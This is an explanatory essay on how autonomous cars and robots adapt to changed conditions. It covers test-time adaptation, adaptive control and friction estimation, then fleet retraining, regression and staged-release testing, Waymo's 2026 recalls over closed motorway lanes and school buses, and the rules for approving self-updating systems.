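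The first check limits sudden changes but not gradual drift, because the average moves too. Each update shifts the average a fifth of the way towards the new value, or by up to 0.001. At ten updates a second, the average can drift by up to 0.6 per minute, a large change for a scale that typically starts near one. The second check should stop much of this drift, but it tests only one past position and cannot show whether the next plan is safe.

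Fang and colleagues tested six driving models on the recorded drives in nuScenes, after adding severe random noise to the images. They measured how much of the damage adaptation repaired:

recovery = (error with noise − error after adaptation) / (error with noise − error without noise)

Noise raised UniAD's average path error from 0.94 m to 1.38 m, and P²-TTA adaptation lowered it to 1.25 m, reversing 29.5% of the increase. Noise also raised the model's collision rate from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation lowered it to 0.72%, reversing 34.8% of the increase. Across the six models, P²-TTA reversed an average of 36.4% of the increase in path error and 30.0% of the increase in collision rate.

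One of the six models inflates the average recovery in path error under noise. Noise increased that model's error by only 0.02 m, and adaptation reversed 94.8% of the increase. For the other five models, adaptation reversed an average of 24.7%. In artificial fog, it reversed an average of 57.6% of the increase in path error but only 23.3% of the increase in collisions, so bringing the path closer to the recorded one did not reduce collisions with other vehicles to the same degree.

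Tests with parts of the method removed show that each part contributed. All figures are for UniAD under severe noise.

| Version | Path error recovered | Added collisions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Perception entropy only | 1.4% | 18.9% |
| Earlier plan only | 20.2% | −6.3% |
| Both losses, no limits or rejection | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| Both losses, no rejection of updates | 21.5% | −1.5% |

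Using only the earlier plan brought the path closer to the recorded one but caused more collisions than no adaptation. Without the rejection step, the full set of losses also slightly increased collisions. Other methods performed nearly as well as P²-TTA when they used the same two losses. A version of EATA removed 32.8% of the added collisions, two percentage points less than P²-TTA, so the combined loss seems to account for much of the benefit.

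The movement signal depends on how accurately the car estimates its own position. In a separate test with motion blur, UniAD recovered more than half of the lost path accuracy when the typical position error was 1 m or less. It recovered 3.9% with errors of 2 m and nothing with errors of 4 m.

Most of these tests were open-loop, which makes the method look better than it would if the model were driving. In nuScenes, a human driver controlled the recorded car, so the observed position reflects what a competent driver did. When the model drives, the observed position mostly reflects its own plan. If the model steers confidently towards a parked lorry, the car ends up where the model planned, and the second loss stays low even though the plan was wrong. P²-TTA also reset the parameters at the start of each short scene, so the nuScenes tests do not measure the long-run decline that Sójka and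 colleagues found.

Fang and colleagues ran five models in closed-loop simulation, on ten routes each. In total, collisions occurred on 18 of the 50 runs with clean images, 33 with noise, and 28 with noise and adaptation. Adaptation therefore removed one-third of the increase seen with noise, close to the open-loop figure, and the overall driving score improved for all five models. But the difference is only five runs, and two of the models had no fewer collisions. Where Fang and colleagues had tried several settings for a model, they reported the one with the best score after adaptation, which makes adaptation look more effective than it would be in a car with settings chosen in advance.

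The method also helped when the shift came from a new city rather than artificial noise. A model trained only on Boston streets made larger errors in three districts of Singapore, and adaptation recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost path accuracy there. On clean images from familiar places, it slightly reduced both kinds of error. On a data-centre graphics card, an update took 20 milliseconds on average and 47 milliseconds for UniAD. At ten frames a second, UniAD's updates would use almost half of the time available per frame, and a car's computer may be slower.

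### Changes that unlabelled images cannot repair

Adaptation without labels works best when the model is already mostly right. Lee and colleagues also tested a network that had learned from computer-game images instead of real streets. It scored 37.7% on ACDC before adaptation, and three rounds of adaptation lowered the average to 37.1% with Tent and 35.8% with CoTTA. By contrast, CoTTA had added about two points to the network that started at 56.7%. A poor starting model learns from too many of its own wrong predictions.

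Adaptation cannot add a missing class to a network. If a network has no category for a horse-drawn cart and assigns it a probability of 0.6 for "lorry" and 0.4 for "car", entropy minimisation makes the network more confident that the cart is a lorry. According to Maharana and colleagues, most methods for continual adaptation assume that the classes stay the same, and the first to allow for new ones appeared only in 2026. Even a method that sets unknown objects aside cannot learn from unlabelled images what a cart is or how it moves, so engineers need to retrain the model on labelled examples.

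Updates also cannot restore information that never reached the sensor, as when fog hides a pedestrian completely.

These methods also cannot correct for a pure concept shift such as black ice. The normalisation statistics stay the same and the network remains confident, so entropy minimisation changes almost nothing. An adaptive controller can respond to the wheel slip instead.

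## Adapting control to changed physical conditions

A car on black ice can measure how the road affects its motion. If its controller commands braking of 5 m/s² and the car slows at only 2 m/s², something about the road, the tyres or the brakes has changed. Adaptive control uses such differences to update a machine's controller, or the model the controller relies on, while the machine runs.

The difference between predicted and actual motion serves as a label. A drone knows its mass and roughly how much thrust its motors produce, so it can calculate the force that its model leaves unexplained:

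y = mass × measured acceleration − thrust − weight

If a 2.6 kg drone accelerates sideways at 1.5 m/s² when its model predicts no sideways motion, the unexplained force is 3.9 N. Each measurement gives the drone a label for its model's error, so at 50 measurements a second it gets 50 labels a second, while a perception network in fog may never get one.

These labels are noisy and arrive only after the machine has moved. They also measure a total effect without identifying its cause. For example, a headwind and a dragging brake can slow a car equally but require different responses.

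### Neural-Fly

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the unexplained force on a drone into two parts:

f ≈ φ(x) × a

Here x is the drone's state, including its speed and attitude. A neural network turns x into features φ, which describe how air pushes on the drone in any wind. The coefficients a describe the current wind.

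The team trained the network in advance on 12 minutes of flight data, two minutes in each of six steady winds from 0 to 6.1 m/s. Training took five minutes on a desktop computer. A second network was trained to predict the wind from the features, and the training penalised features that made the wind easy to predict, so information about the wind had to go into the coefficients.

In flight, the network stays fixed and the controller updates only the coefficients:

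rate of change of a = −λa − PφᵀR⁻¹(φa − y) + Pφᵀs

The first term pulls the coefficients towards zero, at a rate set by λ. The second reduces the error in the predicted force, and the third responds to s, a combination of the drone's position and velocity errors. The matrix P makes updates larger when the coefficients are uncertain, while R makes them smaller when the measurements are noisy. The controller subtracts the predicted force φa from its command to cancel the wind's effect.

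A simplified example uses one coefficient and only the second term, with a fixed gain of 0.1:

new a = a + 0.1 × φ × (y − φ × a)

Suppose φ is 2 and the true coefficient is 2, so the wind pushes with a force of 4 N.

| Updates | Coefficient a | Predicted force | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 N | 4 N |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.60 N | 2.40 N |
| 2 | 1.28 | 2.56 N | 1.44 N |
| 5 | 1.84 | 3.69 N | 0.31 N |
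| 10 | 1.99 | 3.98 N | 0.02 N |

Each update removes 40% of the error, and at 50 updates a second, ten take 0.2 seconds. A higher gain can correct the error faster, but too high a gain makes the controller unstable. With a gain of 0.6, each update overshoots so far that the error grows by 40%.

O'Connell and colleagues flew the drone around a figure of eight 2.5 m wide in a wind tunnel. The table gives the drone's average position error in centimetres. INDI is an established method that estimates the unexplained force directly, without learned features.

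| Wind speed | Conventional controller | INDI | Neural-Fly without learned features | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 10.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 m/s | 9.9 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 m/s | 14.7 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 m/s | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s | 28.2 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

The learned features helped even in winds much stronger than those in the training data. They helped most in the varying wind, where methods that estimate the force directly lag behind each change. Features learned on a different drone, about half as heavy, did almost as well, with an error of 9.4 cm in the strongest wind.

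The drone also flew through gates that left about 12 cm on each side, but in winds averaging only 3.1 m/s. An average error of 8.7 cm would leave little room for larger momentary errors. The indoor tests relied on motion-capture cameras accurate to about 1 cm. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and a breeze of up to 17 km/h, the average error was 7.5 cm, about twice the indoor error in a similar wind.

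### Rapid Motor Adaptation

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) first trained a walking policy in simulation for a 12 kg four-legged robot that walked without a camera. They gave the policy 17 facts about each environment, including the load, the friction and the strength of each motor. An encoder compressed these facts into eight numbers.

A real robot does not have those facts, so the team trained a second network, the adaptation module, to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of commands and movements. The same command moves a leg differently on oil than on concrete, and the module learns to recognise this. It updates its estimate about ten times a second, while the walking policy issues 100 commands a second. No network weights change during use.

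While the module was being trained, the policy walked using the module's own imperfect estimates. If the policy had received the correct values, the module would have learned only from smooth walking, which would have prepared it poorly for a slip.

In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the module, 52.1% without it and 76.2% with the true eight numbers. The module closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the last two. A version that estimated the physical quantities themselves reached only 56.5%. Different combinations of load and friction can have the same effect on movement, so the policy can respond appropriately without a separate value for each.

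The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs, with plastic wrapped around its feet. It also carried up to 12 kg, although it had trained with loads of at most 6 kg. It succeeded in 70% of trials on the stairs of a hiking trail. Sudden drops and tangled legs still caused falls, since half a second of past movement contains no information about a step the robot has not yet touched.

| | Neural-Fly | Rapid Motor Adaptation |
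|---|---|---|
| What changes during use | Coefficients in a force model | Eight inputs to a fixed policy |
| Evidence | Force and tracking errors | Half a second of commands and movements |
| Training data | 12 minutes of real flight | About 1.3 billion simulated steps |
| Proof of stability | Yes, under assumptions | No |

Neural-Fly compares its prediction with each new measurement, so it can correct a wrong coefficient. However, it can only represent forces that its features can express. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) notes this limit for fixed features in general. Rapid Motor Adaptation needs no explicit model of the forces and can learn complicated responses, such as a new gait. But if its module produces a wrong estimate from an unfamiliar pattern of movement, the same network processes the next half-second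 of data and may make the same mistake.

### Newer hardware tests

In *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time*, Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025) extended the idea of learned features to a small wheeled robot, which they tested on an ice rink. Their method updates the coefficients after every movement and gradually discounts old measurements. With a discount of 2% per step, for example, a measurement from 50 steps ago counts 36% as much as a new one. The robot starts with every coefficient at zero and needs only a few seconds of data. Across the tests, the robot had fewer collisions with this method than with a fixed model.

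*LocoFormer* (2025) extends the other approach by giving the policy a much longer memory. When researchers turned a four-legged robot into a three-legged one, it tipped forwards at first but was walking after two to three seconds. In a less stable two-legged arrangement, it walked steadily on its third attempt, using what it had recorded before its earlier falls, but a car cannot learn from crashes in this way.

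Some changes are too large for adaptation within seconds. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a method that uses about 30 minutes of real movement in each new condition to correct a learned simulator, then retrains the policy there. The original policy failed all five trials with a 15 kg load and all five on oiled ground. The retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oiled ground. These gains are large, but they were measured in few trials, and the robot first had to gather about half an hour of data in each difficult condition.

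Adapted values can also help diagnose a change. *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a 39 g drone that adjusted its own control settings in flight. Adding a 23 g weight changed the setting for height errors more than any other setting, while gusts from household fans barely affected it. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) uses explicit estimates of load and joint limits in its hardware trials because engineers can inspect them. A monitor could use such estimates to detect wear that the controller's adjustments might otherwise hide.

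### Estimating road friction

The friction coefficient μ limits how hard a car can brake or turn. On a level road, the maximum deceleration is about μ × g, where g is 9.8 m/s². Once the brakes are on, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs at least 14 m to stop on a dry road with a μ of 0.8, and 57 m on snow with a μ of 0.2.

Ordinary driving reveals little about this limit. Braking at 1.5 m/s² shows only that μ is at least 0.15, which is true of both roads. Ojala (2026) explains in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that friction is hard to observe until the tyre reaches its peak force. Some methods estimate friction earlier from how quickly force rises with slip, but this measure is noisy and does not always match the available grip.

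Ojala compared estimators on a simulated drive with sharp braking and steering over patches of different friction. Standard estimators that run during the drive had average errors of 0.26 to 0.29. Versions that ignored measurements when the tyres were barely slipping had errors of 0.10 to 0.14. Ojala's own method, which processes the whole recording afterwards, had an error of 0.05.

An error of 0.1 in the friction coefficient μ matters most on slippery roads. If μ is 0.3 but the car estimates 0.4, its predicted stopping distance from 15 m/s is 29 m, when it actually needs 38 m. The standard estimators were also badly overconfident. Their error ranges should have contained the true friction 68% of the time but did so only 8% to 38% of the time. Ojala expects all the methods to do worse in natural driving, which seldom brings tyres near their limit.

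There is less evidence from hardware. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) tested a one-tenth-scale car that estimated grip as the highest acceleration it measured without slipping. The estimates were within 5% to 10% of force-gauge measurements, but the tests covered only three surfaces and few trials.

A camera can give an earlier, though rougher, estimate of friction because snow is usually visible before the car reaches it. In *VLM-CASE* (2026), two controllers with fixed assumptions each completed only 6 of 18 runs on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2. A controller that lowered its friction estimate for snow completed all 18 because it slowed down before each bend. The fixed controllers had smaller average lane errors only because their failed runs ended as soon as the car left the lane.

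Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a combination of these methods. The company says its software visually distinguishes snow, slush and ice, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when the car detects lower traction. Cars share their measurements with the rest of the local fleet, so the others can be warned when one slips. Waymo gives no figures for the accuracy of its traction estimates. Shared measurements also go out of date, since a wet road may freeze within two hours.

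### What a stability proof covers

O'Connell and colleagues proved that Neural-Fly's position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖ȧ‖)

using the largest value over time. Here d is the part of the force that the learned features cannot represent, ε is measurement noise and ȧ is how fast the wind coefficients change. The constants C₁ to C₃ depend on the drone and the controller's settings.

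The proof shows that the error stays bounded, but the bound may still be wider than a gate's opening. A sudden gust raises ȧ, and a kind of airflow absent from the training flights may raise d. The theorem also assumes that the planned path is smooth enough and that the drone delivers the force its controller commands. The second assumption fails when the motors reach full power. Adjusting the coefficients cannot then produce more thrust, so the planner has to choose an easier path.

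### Why the motion has to vary

Suppose the air force on a drone is a₁ + a₂ × v, where v is its speed, and the force is 10 N at a steady 5 m/s. Coefficients of 10 and 0 fit this measurement, and so do 0 and 2. At 10 m/s, the first pair gives a force of 10 N and the second gives 20 N. Measuring the force at another speed would determine the coefficients, but repeating the measurement at 5 m/s would not.

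Control engineers call sufficiently varied motion persistent excitation. For features φ, it requires

sum of φᵀφ over every time window ≥ c × I

for some positive c, where I is the identity matrix. This means that every window of a given length must contain information about every combination of coefficients. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, contrast this with finite excitation, which needs enough variety only once, in a set of stored measurements. That is easier to achieve, but old measurements help only while the unknown quantity stays the same.

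Neural-Fly's first term, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, keeps the controller stable without persistent excitation, but it does not ensure that the coefficients are correct. A drone using the wrong pair of coefficients in the example above can follow a steady path accurately, then miscalculate the force when it speeds up.

### Finding the limit without crossing it

Varied motion is dangerous when the unknown quantity is grip. The fastest speed at which a car can take a bend of radius r is

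v = √(μ × g × r)

A car can take a flat bend with a radius of 50 m at up to 19.8 m/s when the coefficient of friction (μ) is 0.8, but only 9.9 m/s when μ is 0.2. If the road is icy, a car that enters the bend at 15 m/s to test its grip will slide off.

A short brake test on a straight, empty road is safer. Braking at 3 m/s² for 0.3 seconds slows the car by about 1 m/s and shows whether the friction coefficient between the tires and the road, μ, is at least about 0.3. If it is lower, the wheels slip briefly while the car is pointed straight ahead. But the test covers only that stretch of road, and a vehicle close behind would make it risky.

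Naveed and colleagues require a safe fallback before any such test. Their planner pairs each informative manoeuvre with one, here a slow drive along the centre of a racetrack. It simulates both with many possible friction values and disturbances, and allows the manoeuvre only if it can bound the probability of failure below a chosen limit. It also limits how much time and effort exploration may take.

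The number of simulations needed rises quickly as the limit on failure probability gets stricter. If none fails, 90 simulations are enough to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 5%, but showing that it is at most 0.1% takes about 4,600. The guarantee applies to each planning decision separately, so a 5% limit would be far too loose for a road car that replans several times a second.

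In simulated racing with a 5% limit, a car that never updated its friction estimate took 244.9 seconds per lap because it had to allow for the worst case. Learning from ordinary racing cut this to 77.1 seconds, and deliberate exploration cut it further to 76.4. Racing already pushes tyres hard, so it provides most of the information needed to estimate friction. A taxi in light traffic would learn much less without deliberate tests.

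A car can also approach the limit of its grip in small steps. In *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car drove repeated laps, and its controller allowed more sideways sliding and faster rotation only after a lap from which the car had recovered. After a failed lap, the controller tightened the limits again. In the paper's tyre model, a tyre at half the slip angle that causes full sliding already produces 87.5% of its maximum sideways force, and the force rises with further slip at only a quarter of its initial rate. A controller could use this flattening as a warning before grip runs out, if its sensors can measure it through the noise that Ojala describes.

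Real driving data near the limit of tire grip are scarce because they are dangerous to collect. *Adapting Generalist Vehicle Models for High-Speed MPC Across Terrains* (2026) addresses this shortage with synthetic examples from a simple vehicle model calibrated on each terrain. *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024), from the Toyota Research Institute, reports that a controller on a real production car could start and control a drift while relearning its vehicle model. That skill could help a car recover after losing grip, if there is enough empty road for it to slide.

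Both step-by-step learning and verified exploration depend on conditions staying the same long enough for what the system has learned to remain valid. Zhao and colleagues kept friction uniform within each run, and Naveed and colleagues assume that it is constant throughout the mission. A patch of black ice just beyond a dry test stretch breaks that assumption, so even a car that accurately estimates the friction under its tires needs a safety margin for the road ahead.

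## Updating a fleet and checking the result

An adaptive controller can correct its friction estimate within seconds, but the correction helps only one car on one stretch of road. Lasting improvements come more slowly, from engineers who collect unusual events from the whole fleet, retrain the software and send every car the new version. Waymo took four weeks to begin installing a fix after seven of its cars drove into motorway roadworks in May 2026, and by October its cars were entering closed lanes again.

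### Finding unusual events

A fleet records far more driving than people can watch, so software selects clips for them to review. It typically selects clips in which the car brakes hard, requests remote assistance or sets off a monitor's alarm. These triggers work poorly for objects the car never detected. For example, a car that fails to detect a ramp closure sign may drive smoothly past it without setting off any of them.

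Engineers run larger, slower models over a car's recordings. These models can use later frames, which the car did not have at the time. A shape that is ambiguous at 80 m may clearly be a cone at 10 m, and software can copy that label back to the earlier frames.

In its 2025 account of its AI, Waymo describes a "Critic" model that searches driverless trips for poor driving. The company then generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation. The critic, the simulator and the driving software all derive from one foundation model, which saves work but could also give all three the same gaps.

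Some events are too rare for a fleet to collect enough examples through ordinary driving. If an event occurs once every two million miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week encounters it only about 100 times a year. Those examples all come from places where the fleet already operates, so few will involve snow if it rarely snows there.

### Simulating weather the fleet has not met

In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator intended to fill such gaps. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive video scenes. Engineers can describe the weather in words, change the road layout or alter what the car does, and the simulator generates matching camera images and lidar data. Waymo's examples include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado and a flooded suburban street. Wayve's GAIA-3, from December 2025, can change a car's path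 through a recorded scene without changing the rest of the scene.

Such simulators allow closed-loop tests of events that would be unsafe to stage. But realistic-looking snow is weak evidence that the simulated sensors behave like real ones. Ordinary video contains no lidar echoes, so a simulator has to infer snow's effect on them from the lidar recordings in its training data. Earlier research found that scores in artificial fog barely predicted scores in real fog, and scores from a learned simulator also need to be compared with scores in real conditions.

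Engineers can check simulated weather against real weather that the fleet has recorded. For example, they can add simulated rain to a recording of a clear-weather drive and run the driving software on it. If the software detects 94% of vehicles in the simulated rain but only 81% on a real rainy drive along the same street, the simulated rain is too easy. They can't check a simulated tornado this way if the fleet has never recorded a real one.

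### Regression tests

Retraining can repair one behaviour and damage another, so engineers run the old and new versions on the same library of scenarios. The total number of failures is a poor summary of the result. Suppose the old version fails 200 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 150. The new version may have fixed 120 failures and introduced 70. A standard test for paired results compares the two numbers:

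(fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = (120 − 70)² / 190 = 13.2

If the update made no difference, a value above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But the test gives every scenario equal weight, and one of the 70 new failures might involve a school bus, so someone has to review each failure individually.

Engineers also have to recalibrate the monitor's thresholds and the planner's error bounds for each release, because a new version can take the car into different situations. That kind of change alone ruined the coverage of the robot arm's prediction sets.

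### Staged release and rollback

A company can limit the damage from a bad release by installing it on a few cars first. If a fault appears on average once every M miles, the chance of meeting it at least once in m miles is

1 − exp(−m / M)

| Miles driven with the new version | Fault every 10,000 miles | Fault every million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 200,000 | Over 99.9% | 18% |
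| 3,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A small first stage therefore catches common faults well but often misses the rare ones that lead to recalls. It still reduces how many cars are exposed to those rare faults.

If the new version does worse, the company can roll back to the previous one, but this works only if the previous version lacks the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a case where rolling back might have worked. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through field monitoring and installed new software in steps between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered software from the release of 20 August onwards, which suggests that an update had introduced the fault. If so, returning to the older version would have removed the fault, along with every improvement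 made since.

Waymo's update to prevent school-bus violations may not have worked. Most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed.

### The closed-lane recalls

Waymo's trouble with closed motorway lanes went through the same cycle three times in 2026.

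| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts motorway driving until it has improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts motorway driving again |
| 8 June | Its safety board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
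| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software; motorway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo issues another update |
| 9 November | Three cars enter closed lanes on Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its motorways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

According to NHTSA's amended report of 2 July, the software behind the June recall had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards, or both. The remedy addressed both errors, whereas a better cone detector would have fixed only the first. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in roadworks, which is a sensible response to weak evidence. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance and to give remote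 assistants more ability to help a car that had entered them.

The November recall was for a similar defect, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The October incidents may have come from the original faults, a later release that weakened the repair, or closure layouts that the tests did not include, and each cause would need a different correction.

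Accounts differ on whether the Burlingame incident happened before or after the latest update. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives 5 November, the day before the update. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) gives 9 November, based on the recall documents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the incident in the previous week, so the cars almost certainly entered the closed lanes on 9 November, three days after an update meant to reduce that risk.

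California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless motorway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED, it pointed out that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrections. The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended motorway rides in its other markets too. Potter says the DMV wants proof, before motorway rides resume, that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

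Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the October and November lane incidents. At least 15 of the 24 events in the two recalls fell on three days, which makes it hard to accept the company's description of the episodes behind the ban as "largely isolated". Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure.

This clustering also affects how to test a repair. A million uneventful miles that include only ten closures test the repair about ten times. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 different closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that vehicles enter fewer than 1% of closures.

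### The hand-signal recall

On the same day in November, Waymo filed a separate recall over junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, so the software probably treated losing sight of the officer as the end of the instruction.

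A car should obey an instruction to stop until it has evidence that the instruction has ended. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

### Repair and restriction

A recall remedy can change how the software behaves or where the company allows it to drive. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists the restriction on motorway driving as an interim measure and the software update as a remedy still under development. The flood recall began in the same way.

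Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) is quick and often easy for engineers to verify, but it leaves the fault in place. A car can tell from its map whether a road is a motorway, so a ban on all motorways is simple to enforce. A ban on motorways with roadworks is much harder to enforce, because crews move cones overnight and some closures are unplanned. The car would have to detect some roadworks itself, which depends partly on the ability that failed.

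Checking a repair requires evidence of how the system behaves in the conditions that caused the failure. In June, Waymo resumed motorway driving nine days after it began installing the new software. Simulations and supervised tests may have started earlier, but the fleet could not have encountered many different closures in nine days of driving.

Lifting a restriction is therefore a kind of release, and a company can also do it in stages. Cars could return first to motorways with no planned work, then to those with mapped closures. Before then, a company can collect evidence without passengers. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on motorways with trained specialists behind the wheel. As of early December 2026, the restriction is the only measure in place for the closed-lane defect, and Waymo is still working on the final remedy.

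### Approving a system that changes itself

Engineers usually use a safety case to justify putting an autonomous system on the road. Hodge and colleagues define a safety case as documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments. Each claim in it applies within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system is designed to operate in. Independent testers check the model before deployment, and the developer has to keep the case valid for as long as the system operates. If monitoring shows that the system has broken a safety requirement, this can invalidate the case.

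If the software is fixed, every car runs the version that testers examined. A model that updates itself ten times a second goes through 36,000 versions an hour, and each car ends up with a different one. Its behaviour also depends on the order in which it encountered different conditions. Ten stretches of road, each with one of four kinds of weather, allow more than a million sequences. After a crash, investigators would have to reconstruct the parameters the car was using at the time before they could reproduce the error.

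The simplest approach is to freeze the model and change it only through tested releases. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that stay frozen after approval. A system with frozen weights can still adapt in some ways. The four-legged robot that adjusted to oil and heavy loads kept its networks fixed and changed eight numbers that described its surroundings. But freezing delays fixes, so a perception model that fails in an unfamiliar kind of fog will keep failing until the next release.

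A second option is to let the system adapt within bounds that engineers have tested in advance. This is realistic when few quantities change. Testing every combination of five values for each of those eight numbers takes 390,625 simulated runs. With 30,000 parameters, testing only the lower and upper limits of each would take 2 to the power of 30,000 runs, so developers would need a mathematical proof or a much weaker statistical argument. P²-TTA accepts an update only if it improves an earlier prediction, which is a useful filter but does not define a tested range.

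The EU's AI Act uses a form of this second option for high-risk systems that keep learning. A change does not require a new assessment if the provider specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it. But most of the Act does not apply to cars, which fall under vehicle-approval law.

The third option is to put a fixed monitor around the adaptive part. Approval can then depend mainly on the monitor and a simple fallback controller, as in the Simplex architecture. For example, the monitor might reject any path on which the car could not stop within the clear distance ahead, whichever version of the model proposed it. This protects only against errors that the monitor can detect. A car has plenty of room to stop in an empty closed lane, so that rule would not have kept Waymo's cars out of the roadworks. To keep them out, a monitor would have to recognise closures independently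 of the model.

In perception, self-updating models decline over the long run, so frozen releases are currently the strongest choice. Bounded adaptation is easier to defend in control, where the machine can measure its own errors and adjusting a few coefficients may be enough. A fixed monitor is worth having in both cases.

### What rules and standards require

The rules differ in legal force and in how far they specify the result.

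| Document | Status in December 2026 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Draft UN Regulation No. 185 | Open to objections until late January 2027 | Approval of automated driving systems |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | In force since 2021 | Software updates |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | Approval of fully automated vehicles |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022; voluntary | Hazards without a malfunction |
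| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024; voluntary | Safety of AI in road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023; voluntary | Safety cases for autonomous products |

The EU regulation requires a fully automated vehicle to recognise the boundaries of its ODD and, when it reaches one, carry out a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition. Under the draft UN regulation, the system should likewise recognise when it can no longer operate within its ODD and respond safely. UL 4600 calls for the developer to argue in the safety case that the vehicle stays acceptably safe even when it leaves the ODD abruptly, as in a sudden storm. These provisions are of little help if the system fails to detect that it has left its ODD.

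The draft UN regulation combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reporting from vehicles in service. A companion text covers countries, such as the United States, that do not approve vehicle types before sale. Those countries have to put the text into their own law before it binds anyone.

ISO 21448 covers harm caused by systems in which nothing has broken, such as a car that misjudges a line of cones. It calls for developers to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, including by monitoring systems in the field, and allows narrowing the ODD as one way to reduce risk. ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional document that may later become a full standard, extends this work to machine learning, with guidance on training data, testing and measures during operation.

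UL 4600 links monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold. A developer might claim that its cars enter fewer than one in 300 of the closed lanes they meet. If the fleet exceeds that rate, the claim is false and the developer must revise the system or the safety case. The standard lets the developer set the threshold, so a company can comply and still choose a weak one.

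Under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, a manufacturer must record which software each vehicle runs, protect updates from tampering and check whether a change affects anything the authorities approved. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to its previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not oblige anyone to roll back an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly. The regulation also relies on distinct software versions, which a model that changes itself between releases does not have.

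In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, acts mostly through investigations and recalls. NHTSA says a manufacturer that issues a recall must file eight quarterly reports, then three annual ones. These reports mainly give the number of vehicles that have received the remedy. By that measure, Waymo completed its June recall on 29 June, when the last of its driverless cars got the new software.
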